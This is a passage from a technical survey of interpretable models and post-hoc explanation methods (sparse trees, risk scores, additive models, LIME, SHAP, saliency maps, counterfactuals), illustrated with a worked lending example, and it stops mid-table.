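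### What the authors of 617 papers claimed

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined what papers were about rather than counting names or citations. They collected papers from three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, between 2023 and 2025, and kept those whose abstracts contained "explainable", "interpretable" or the matching nouns and whose main subject was the explainability of models. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash helped select the 617 papers and answered twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims.

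| What the authors claimed | Average share of papers |
|---|---|
| To study mainly models that are interpretable by construction | 50% |
| To study mainly post-hoc explanations of black boxes | 25% |
| To propose a new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| To test the faithfulness of explanations | 56% |
| To run a user study | 11% |
| To give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |

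The top two rows are surprising because Moshkovitz and colleagues define XAI as post-hoc explanation and distinguish it from interpretable models. They searched for "interpretable" to catch post-hoc work described that way, but their selection also included many papers whose authors claim to offer interpretable models instead. The figures for user studies and definitions therefore describe a mixture of the two fields, not XAI as they define it.

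Many of the models in the top row may not be interpretable in Rudin's sense either. Only 16% of the papers were mainly about models other than neural networks, so many of the "interpretable by construction" models were probably networks with some readable component rather than short rule lists. The language model recorded what authors claimed, and nobody checked whether a person could follow the models.

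The percentages are also uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks were spread over twenty questions, which is too few per question to estimate accuracy on any single one, including the question about interpretability by construction. The top two rows also seem to cover more papers than the others. For ICML 2023, the published fractions for those two questions are consistent with a total of 52 papers, while the fractions for the other eighteen are consistent with 38.

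Despite these problems, the records support one conclusion, that faithfulness tests are not confined to papers described as mainly post-hoc. Many more authors claimed to test faithfulness than claimed to study mainly post-hoc explanations. A faithfulness test would be pointless for the lender's four-row table, but it makes sense for a neural network that is only partly readable and for mechanistic research, which was the main subject of 19% of the papers.

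The balance between the two kinds of work also depends on the venue. Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the analysis on papers from two 2025 conferences. At CVPR, which covers computer vision, 38% of the papers claimed interpretability by construction and 15% claimed post-hoc explanation. At ACL, which covers language processing, the shares were 30% and 31%. User studies were more common at both conferences, at roughly 19%.

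### Which overlaps remain unmeasured

The overlap in words is well documented, and it is large enough to make other kinds of overlap hard to measure by keyword. Researchers have measured citation links between disciplines and between topics, but none of these studies measured the links between interpretable modelling and post-hoc explanation, so Leblanc's claim that the two literatures are disjoint remains untested. Testing it would require labelling papers by method rather than by terminology, then using Cunningham and Greene's formula to compare citations within each group with citations between them.

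The same labels could be used to count authors who publish in both fields. Rudin, the best-known critic of post-hoc explanation, is one example, having co-written the 617-paper review with researchers who develop post-hoc methods. Jacovi's figures on collaboration between disciplines can't show whether this is unusual.

The review gives the share of papers that claim each approach, but not the share that combine the two, which Leblanc recommends doing. It also doesn't break down faithfulness tests and user studies by approach, so the low rate of user studies could come mainly from authors who assume that an interpretable model needs no testing, mainly from authors who test only whether an explanation matches its model, or equally from both.

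## How interpretable models are built

Researchers make a model interpretable mostly by restricting it during training. Rudin and colleagues write the general problem as:

minimize average loss(*f*) + *C* × penalty(*f*), subject to a constraint on *f*

The model *f* must come from a chosen class, such as decision trees. The loss measures how badly *f* fits past cases, and *C* is the weight of the penalty. A penalty discourages complicated models. For example, the lender could add a small penalty for each question in its tree. A constraint instead forbids models that are too complicated, such as trees with more than three questions.

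### Sparse decision trees

A sparse decision tree has few leaves, which are the end points where the tree makes a prediction. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, score a tree as:

score = share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

A lower score is better, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. Suppose the lender has 400 old loans, 100 from each row of its table, and the loans in each row defaulted at exactly the rate shown. Each leaf predicts whichever outcome was more common among its loans. With λ set to one percentage point, the trees compare as follows.

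| Tree | Leaves | Misclassified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 1 | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| Ask only about missed payments | 2 | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| Ask about missed payments, then about debt if there was one | 3 | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| Ask everyone both questions | 4 | 22.5% | 26.5% |

The best tree has three leaves and is equivalent to the rule "refuse if both", which reproduces all the lender's decisions. A fourth leaf would separate applicants with a 10% risk from those with a 20% risk, but the lender approves both groups, so the leaf would add a point to the penalty without preventing any errors. If λ were above five points, the best choice would be to lend to everyone.

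Neither question reduces the errors on its own, so an algorithm that accepted only questions that reduce errors immediately would ask none and lend to everyone. The standard algorithms, CART and Quinlan's C4.5, avoid this by choosing the question that best separates the outcomes on a statistical measure such as entropy. But they are greedy, which means they pick the question that looks best at each point and never revise it. On a small benchmark called Monk 2, Rudin and colleagues show a CART tree with 16 leaves that classifies about 69% of unseen cases correctly and an optimized tree with nine leaves that classifies about 73% correctly.

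There are far too many possible trees to compare every one. For ten yes/no features, Hu and colleagues count 1,000 trees with at most two questions on any path, about 5 million with at most three, and about 10²¹ with at most four. Finding the best tree is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Hu and colleagues make the search manageable by proving that large groups of trees cannot contain the best one. Suppose the lender's program has found the tree that scores 25.5% and now considers trees in which "missed a payment" is a leaf, with no further question. Half of the 200 applicants who missed a payment defaulted, so the leaf gets 100 of the 400 loans wrong, or 25%, whatever it predicts. Any such tree has at least two leaves, so its score is at least 27%. The program can discard all of these trees without checking how they classify the other applicants.

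A tree's first question also splits the applicants into two non-overlapping groups. A program can therefore find the best subtree for each group separately, as *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) explains.

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which the average accuracy gap between greedy and optimal trees was only one or two percentage points, though it reached ten on some datasets. But someone with a poor greedy tree can't tell whether a better tree of the same size exists. The paper's own method, SPLIT, searches thoroughly for the questions near the top of the tree and uses greedy choices to estimate the rest. On bicycle rental data, it took about ten seconds, against about 1,000 for the full search, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Babbar and colleagues also use SPLIT to approximate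 the Rashomon set, so that people can choose among many good trees.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives each feature a small whole number of points. A risk score adds a table that converts the total into a probability. CHADS₂, a well-known example, estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9% and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose the features and points.

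*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents RiskSLIM, an algorithm that chooses a risk score's points from data. It minimizes the logistic loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, plus a fixed penalty for each feature used. The points must be whole numbers in a narrow range, such as −5 to 5.

Fitting ordinary decimal weights and then rounding them can distort the model. In an example from *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first feature now has the same weight as the next two, and the last three drop out, even if together they mattered.

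Choosing the points by optimization also lets users impose conditions. They can limit the number of features, require that a model which uses sex also includes high blood pressure, or cap the difference in predictions between two groups. RiskSLIM can prove that it has found the best score under those conditions. If that score is poor, the user knows that the conditions are too strict, whereas with a handmade score the method could be at fault. The proof can take hours. On a difficult artificial dataset with 20 features, RiskSLIM found a good score in nine minutes but needed almost four hours to find the best one.

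Liu and colleagues' method finishes within minutes and produces a pool of scores that are about equally good, though it doesn't prove that they are optimal. Two of its scores for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant share most of their features, but one also uses an oval shape and the other an age of 45 or over. For a patient of 65 whose lesion has a well-defined edge and none of the other signs used in the scores, one score adds −5 and 3 to get −2, which means a 23% risk. The other adds −5, 1 and 3 to get −1, which means 22%. The data give little reason to prefer either score, so doctors can choose the one that makes more sense to them.

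### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves:

*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each *f* is a function of a single feature, so people can plot and read it. The function *g* sets the scale on which the model adds these terms. For probabilities, this scale is usually the logarithm of the odds, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, but plain percentages make the lender's example easier to follow.

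*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced software for one popular version, the explainable boosting machine, which learns its curves from many small decision trees. For the lender, it would start by predicting the average default rate, 32.5%, for everyone. Applicants who have missed a payment default 17.5 points more often than that, and the others 17.5 points less often. The algorithm adds only a small part of this difference, say a tenth, to its predictions. It then uses debt to predict the remaining errors, again adds a tenth, and goes back to missed payments. After many rounds, the contributions settle at plus or minus 17.5 points for missed payments and plus or minus 12.5 for debt.

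The steps are small so that the order of the features hardly matters, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes. With full steps, the algorithm could attribute most of the combined effect of two related features to the one it fitted first. For a feature with many values, such as age, each small tree splits the range in a few places. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains that the trees for one feature add up to a single curve made of flat segments.

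With equal weight on the four kinds of applicant, the lender's additive model gives these predictions.

| High debt | Missed payment | True risk | Additive model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 2.5% | Lend |
| Yes | No | 20% | 27.5% | Lend |
| No | Yes | 30% | 37.5% | Lend |
| Yes | Yes | 70% | 62.5% | Refuse |

The model makes every decision correctly, but its risk estimates are all off by 7.5 points. They are off because the effect of a missed payment depends on debt, and an additive model has to use one number for that effect, here 35 points. The errors would matter if the lender also used the predictions to set interest rates.

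A pairwise term, which depends on two features at once, fixes the problem. For the lender, it adds 7.5 points for applicants with both features or neither and subtracts 7.5 for the rest, so the predictions match the table exactly. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm that chooses such terms when there are many features. It fits the best model it can with single-feature curves, then ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the top few. People can read each pairwise term as a heat map.

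These models can still become very large. Explainable boosting machines include a term for every feature, even an irrelevant one, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). Caruana and colleagues built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could take in the whole model, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's risk and read the first few. In Lipton's vocabulary, the model is decomposable but not simulatable. The top six terms explain only part of a prediction, even though each is exactly what the model used.

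### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules found that, surprisingly, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send patients with asthma home would have put them in danger.

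The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they didn't know what other patterns might need correcting. They therefore chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but had a single weight for asthma that they could change.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients and an additive model of 46 single-feature terms and ten pairwise ones. The model again treated asthma as lowering the risk, which anyone could see from the asthma graph. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 conference talk, reports that the 1990s program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease,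 so nobody had noticed those patterns. An expert can delete a misleading term or redraw its graph without retraining the rest of the model.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have caught the problem. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so those with asthma had also tended to survive, and a model would score better by rating them as low-risk. This is a strong reason to inspect how a model makes its predictions as well as test its accuracy.

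The readable model showed only the pattern, and people had to know how hospitals treated asthma to see why the pattern was dangerous. The records also couldn't show how high the corrected risk should be, since they mostly described asthmatics who had received intensive care. Researchers could have found this particular pattern in a neural network by switching asthma on and off and watching the prediction change, and they could have repeated the test for each of the 46 features. But a network can combine features in ways that this test would miss, whereas the additive model had no terms beyond the 56 shown.

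### Networks with prototypes or named concepts

Trees, scores and curves don't suit images, so some researchers instead build neural networks with one stage that people can interpret. Rudin and colleagues describe two main designs.

The first design compares new cases with learned examples, called prototypes. ProtoPNet, a network for recognizing birds, converts each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers, measures its similarity to stored patches from training photographs, and combines the similarities into a score for each species. During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the most similar real patch from the same species, so that people can look at it. They can then see that the network classified a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head resembles one stored head and its wing bars resemble stored wing bars. Its accuracy on 200 species was comparable to that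 of black-box networks.

In the other design, the concept bottleneck, the network first predicts named concepts and then uses only those concepts to predict the outcome. Suppose the lender's network reads scanned bank statements, estimates whether the applicant has high debt and whether they have missed a payment, and looks up the risk in the four-row table. If a credit officer sees that the network wrongly recorded a missed payment for someone with high debt, the officer can correct the error, and the predicted risk falls from 70% to 20%.

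Researchers disagree about whether these networks are interpretable. Rudin and colleagues, some of whom have developed such networks, raise some of the clearest doubts. A person may not be able to follow how the network gets from the image to the similarities or concepts. The officer can check whether "missed payment" is true but can't see how the network computed it. Rudin and colleagues therefore distinguish fully interpretable models from partially interpretable ones, and usually prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data.

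The readable stage can also mislead. A network trained on mammograms might adopt text on the image as a prototype, which helps in training but has nothing to do with cancer. Even when the prototype is sensible, a reader can't tell from two similar heads whether the network matched their colour or their shape. Other researchers have developed a separate method to find out, which explains the interpretable model after training.

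A network can predict each concept correctly and still mix information about one concept into its number for another. Its number for "high debt" might be 0.8 for most people with high debt but 0.95 for those who have also missed a payment. The final stage could then use the debt number to detect missed payments, so correcting the "missed payment" concept would not fully correct the prediction. Concept whitening trains the network to keep chosen concepts separate, but it leaves some of the network's units unrestricted.

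The step from concepts to outcome may also be opaque. Some designs use a weighted sum, which may be too simple for the task. Others use another neural network and explain it with post-hoc measures of importance, which is where interpretable machine learning and explainable AI overlap most clearly.

### How researchers judge these models

Researchers usually judge interpretable models by their accuracy on unseen cases and their size. For risk scores, they also check calibration, meaning whether about 20% of people given a 20% risk have the outcome. Size usually means the number of leaves, rules or features. Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. One of those studies also found that, among trees with the same number of leaves, people preferred deep ones to shallow ones, so the number of leaves doesn't fully measure how readable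 a tree is. Rudin and colleagues add that a model can be too simple, because people distrust very short accounts of complicated matters.

A model should also agree with what people know about the domain. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) replace the curves of an additive model with small neural networks, one for each feature or pair of features. They restrict these networks so that, for example, the price changes smoothly with a feature or only rises with it. In their framework, experts list the requirements in advance, and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets all of them. Checking a model against the list is easy, but it doesn't test whether anyone understands the model, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme would class it as a functionally grounded evaluation.

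Finally, experts inspect the model and may change it. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate additive model first and then adding or removing terms on expert advice, even though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. Experts may, however, delete a surprising pattern that is true or keep a false one that sounds plausible. In the pneumonia model, for example, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, but they are unsure whether the second is real. They propose training on another sample to see if it persists, but a pattern can persist and still be misleading, as the asthma pattern was.

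## How explanations of black-box models are computed

Suppose the lender now uses a neural network that gives the same four risks as its table, and the lender refuses an applicant who has high debt and a missed payment. High debt alone raises the predicted risk from 10% to 20%, and a missed payment alone raises it to 30%. If each feature added the same amount regardless of the other, an applicant with both would have a 40% risk. The network predicts 70%, so another 30 percentage points come from the combination. Researchers can explain this prediction in several ways, and the explanations differ mostly in how they treat those 30 points.

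### Local surrogates

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to find out which features matter to a model's output near one particular case. More than 21,000 papers had cited their work by January 2025, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?* The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that people can recognize, such as the words in a review or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
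2. Make variants of the case by switching off random parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a simple model to the black box's outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted variants the most.

The fitted surrogate *g* minimizes:

sum over variants *z* of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

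Here *f* is the black box and Ω is a penalty for complexity, often a strict limit on the number of features. The weight π(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the variant's distance from the original. The user sets the kernel width, σ. If σ is small, only close variants count.

The lender has just four kinds of applicant, so it can use all of them instead of a random sample. A linear surrogate then gives each feature a fixed number of points.

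| Cases that count | Points for debt | Points for missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| All four, equally | 25 | 35 |
| All four, with a kernel width of 1 | 32 | 42 |
| Only the applicant and the two cases that differ in one feature | 40 | 50 |

The points rise as the fit becomes more local because removing either feature from this applicant also removes the 30 points that the combination adds. The most local surrogate fits its three cases exactly, but it predicts a risk of −20% for an applicant with neither feature. The equal-weight surrogate is the same formula as the lender's additive model, so it is off by 7.5 points for everyone.

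None of these widths is correct. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the width as difficult, if not impossible, to set sensibly when nobody knows the shape of the black box's function, which is usually why people want an explanation. It also warns that random sampling gives the surrogate different training data on every run unless the user fixes the random seed. Fixing the seed makes the explanation repeatable but does not make it more accurate.

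The user also has to choose the parts in step 1, the way to switch them off, and the type of surrogate. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), poor choices can make the explanation unfaithful or unstable. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". Greying out patches can't explain that label, because the colour is a property of the whole picture. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the variants and showing users the result. That would catch some failures, but the lender's most local surrogate would get a perfect score because a formula with three adjustable numbers can always fit these three cases.

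### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between two outputs. Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. The lender first has to choose someone to compare the refused applicant with. If it chooses an applicant with neither feature, there are 60 points to divide. It then adds the two features one at a time, in both orders, and averages each feature's effect across the two orders.

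| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 10% to 20%: 10 points | 20% to 70%: 50 points |
| Missed payment first | 30% to 70%: 40 points | 10% to 30%: 20 points |
| Average | 25 points | 35 points |

The general formula for feature *i* is:

φᵢ = sum over sets *S* of [|*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *d* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The factorial term is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

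Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They set three requirements for explanations that give each feature a score. The scores, together with a starting value, must add up to the model's output. An absent feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

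The proof applies only after the user decides what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the user must fill in a value, and different values give different results.

| Refused applicant compared with | Points for debt | Points for missed payment | Points divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither feature | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Applicant with high debt only | 0 | 50 | 50 |
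| Applicant with a missed payment only | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Average of the four kinds of applicant | 16.25 | 21.25 | 37.5 |

The last row is the average of four separate comparisons, including one with an identical applicant, which gives zero for both features. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that a comparison with a population is always such an average, as long as the user fills in absent features independently of the present ones.

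A single comparison is easier to understand but harder to justify. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), one common choice is to set every feature to zero, but no person has zero height and weight. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single comparison only when there is an informative reference value.

Filling in features separately can also create combinations that never occur in real life. Absent features can instead be filled in from people who match the applicant on the features already present, but then a feature can get credit even if the model never uses it. Suppose the lender also asks whether applicants have a store card. Everyone with high debt has one and nobody else does, but the network doesn't use the answer. In a comparison with the average applicant, filling in features separately gives the card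 zero points. Filling them in from matching people gives 22.5 points to the missed payment and 7.5 each to the card and the debt, because knowing whether someone has the card is as informative as knowing whether their debt is high.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), who compare eight versions of Shapley values in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The version based on matching people also has a practical problem. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds it highly sensitive to sparse data, which is plausible because few past applicants may match on a long list of features.

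Exact calculation requires the output for every subset of features, and 30 features have about a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear surrogate to the outputs, as LIME does but with different weights. A subset of *k* features gets the weight:

(*d* − 1) ÷ [(number of subsets of size *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

This weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly in those two cases. For the lender, it must give 10% to an applicant with neither feature and 70% to one with both. The two remaining subsets have equal weight, so the best fit divides the 30 points from the combination equally. Debt gets 10 + 15 = 25 points and the missed payment gets 20 + 15 = 35. (The equal-weight surrogate gave the same numbers because, with two features, it averages the same effects.)

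When a model has many features, Shapley values are estimated by sampling. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict them, which is fast enough for checking card payments as they happen. Users of that system rely on an approximate explanation of a black box, so the researchers compared its output with Kernel SHAP run on large samples and found little error.

### Gradients and saliency maps

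A photograph has too many pixels for most of these calculations, so researchers often use the network's gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, choose a class, such as "dog", and compute the gradient of its score for every pixel and colour. The brightness of a pixel on their saliency map is:

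*M* = largest value, over the three colours, of |∂(class score) ÷ ∂(pixel's colour value)|

Bright pixels in the map are those where a small change would affect the score most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, an operation already used to train it. By comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one image with LIME.

A gradient can miss a feature that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 without the input. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline *x*′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*:

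attribution of feature *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) × average gradient for *i* along the line

The attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps along the line to get within 5% of that total, and they advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is too far off. The user again has to choose a baseline. They recommend a black image for object recognition, but a black pixel in the input then gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on its being black.

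The lender can compute both plain and integrated gradients if its network also accepts values between 0 and 1. Suppose the risk in percent is 10 + 10*d* + 20*m* + 30*dm*, where *d* stands for debt and *m* for a missed payment. For the refused applicant, both equal 1, and the plain gradients are 40 for debt and 50 for the missed payment. With the applicant who has neither feature as the baseline, the integrated gradients are 25 and 35.

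Integrated gradients match the Shapley values here, but not always. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values divide it equally. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and, like Rudin's maps for the husky and the flute, they may barely differ between classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get a clearer picture from one of the network's last layers, where units respond to things like parts of objects. Such a layer contains many small grids, called feature maps, and each one records where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradients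 of the class score over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and drops any negative values:

heat map = positive part of the sum over *k* of α*ₖ* × *Aₖ*

Here *Aₖ* is a feature map and α*ₖ* is its weight. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heat map for "cat" covers only the cat. The map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for some common networks, so it can locate the cat but not show whether the network relied on the cat's stripes. The user chooses the class and the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that earlier layers were much worse at separating classes.

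### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. Such people may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and none of these aims requires the company to reveal how its model works. The algorithm looks for an altered case *x*′ that minimizes:

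λ × (*f*(*x*′) − desired output)² + distance between *x* and *x*′

The search starts with a small λ, so that staying close to the original input matters most, and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The refused applicant has two counterfactuals. Clearing the debt lowers the risk to 30%, and removing the missed payment lowers it to 20%. The lender refuses applicants whose risk is above 50%, so either change would reverse the decision. Each changes one feature, so neither is closer unless the lender decides that one kind of change counts for more. The applicant may be able to pay off the debt but can't undo a missed payment. The second counterfactual is still useful if the payment was wrongly recorded as missed, because it shows that correcting the record would be enough to reverse the decision.

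The explanation can depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, then searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3 would have needed a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. This measure favoured changing grades because they vary over a much smaller range than test scores. They then divided each change by how much that feature typically varies and added up the absolute values, which favours changing few features. With this measure, the student's grades stayed the same and the test score rose to 34.9.

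For the Black students in their examples, the counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, just as telling the refused applicant to clear the debt doesn't mean that the missed payment had no effect.

Wachter and colleagues do not model how one feature affects another. If the applicant cleared the debt by skipping other bills, the lender might record a new missed payment and refuse again. An algorithm may also fail to find the closest case with a different decision, which *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls a strong counterfactual. The paper calls any case with a different decision a weak counterfactual. In practice, search algorithms guarantee only the weak kind.

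### Correct answers that seem to conflict

Two credit officers can both be right when one tells the refused applicant that debt accounts for 25 points of the risk and the other says that clearing the debt would lower the risk by 40 points.

| Question about the refused applicant | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| What is its share of the difference from an applicant with neither feature? | 25 points | 35 points |
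| What is its share of the difference from the average applicant? | 16.25 points | 21.25 points |
| How far would the risk fall if only this feature changed? | 40 points | 50 points |
| Would the lender then approve the loan? | Yes, at 30% | Yes, at 20% |

The answers to the third question add up to 90 points, which is more than the applicant's whole risk. The sum includes the 30 points from the combination twice, because removing either feature removes all of them. Shapley values include those points once, split between the two features.

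Using the answer to one question to answer another can lead to a wrong conclusion. An applicant with a 70% risk who is told that debt accounts for 25 points of it might expect a risk of 45% after paying off the debt. If the lender refused everyone above 40%, the applicant would conclude that paying it off was pointless, when it would bring the risk down to 30% and get the loan approved.

Users could avoid this mistake if explanations came with the question and the comparison they were meant for, but there are so many methods that it is easy to lose track of what each is for. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that they used 16 feature attribution techniques between them.

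### Faithfulness, stability, brevity and usefulness

The main standard for a post-hoc explanation is faithfulness to the model. One way to test faithfulness is to explain a model whose workings are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse linear models that used at most ten words to classify a review, and LIME identified more than 90% of those words. This shows that LIME can find the right features, but not that it gives them the right weights. The lender's surrogates would all pass this test, whether they gave debt 25 points or 40.

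For a real black box, researchers usually rely on masking tests like the one by Shrikumar and colleagues, which remove features in order of their supposed importance. These tests also use only the ranking, so they can't distinguish scores of 25 and 35 from scores of 40 and 50. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the prediction may deteriorate merely because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. They also criticize tests that check whether a map highlights the object in a photograph, because a faithful map would fail if the network was using the background.

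Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure it as:

change in the attributions ÷ change in the model's output

Researchers divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, so that an explanation isn't penalised for following a real change in the model's behaviour. A lower number is better. With LIME, they can also repeat the calculation on the same case, where any difference between the explanations must come from the sampling.

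A brief explanation usually names few features or gives most of the points to a few. Brevity can conflict with the other aims. If the lender limited LIME to one feature, the explanation would mention only the missed payment, and the applicant wouldn't learn that paying off the debt would be enough.

Fewer studies test whether explanations are useful to people, although Ribeiro and colleagues included some such tests from the start. In one, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing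 the pictures again.

An explanation that scores well on standards that are easier to measure, such as faithfulness and brevity, may still not be useful. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, these measures were poor predictors of how clear people found an explanation or how much it helped them decide.

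## Mathematical links and limits

In the lender's example, the additive model, the equal-weight surrogate and the Shapley values all give 25 points to high debt and 35 to a missed payment. Some of this agreement holds for every model, but the rest occurs only because the example has two features.

### Shapley values and additive models

Any model's output splits into terms, one for each set of features. If the comparison is an applicant with neither feature, the refused applicant's 70% consists of 10 points of starting risk, 10 for debt, 20 for the missed payment, and 70 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 30 for the combination. (The last calculation adds 10 back because the two subtractions remove the starting risk twice.) In general:

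term for *S* = sum over subsets *L* of *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|) × *v*(*L*)

Here *v*(*L*) is again the model's output when only the features in *L* are present. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, use these terms to connect the two sets of methods. A generalized additive model is a model in which only the small terms exist, and the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

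φᵢ = *i*'s own term + ½ × (sum of its pairwise terms) + ⅓ × (sum of its three-way terms) + …

For the lender, this gives the same 25 and 35 points as before. The fractions come from the orders in which features can be added. A pairwise term takes effect only when both of its features are present, so it counts toward the one added later, and each feature is the later one in half of all orders. A three-way term counts toward the last of its three features to be added, and each is last in a third of the orders.

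If the model has no terms that combine features, there are no joint effects to divide among them. Each feature's Shapley value is then the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average. This holds if the user fills in absent features independently of the present ones, or if the features are statistically independent. In either case, explaining a prediction with Shapley values gives the same answer as reading the model's curves. When Bordt and von Luxburg ran Kernel SHAP on a trained additive model, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

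For other models, Shapley values lose information. Suppose a second lender uses an additive formula that starts at 10% and adds 25 percentage points for debt and 35 for a missed payment.

| | Neither | High debt only | Missed payment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
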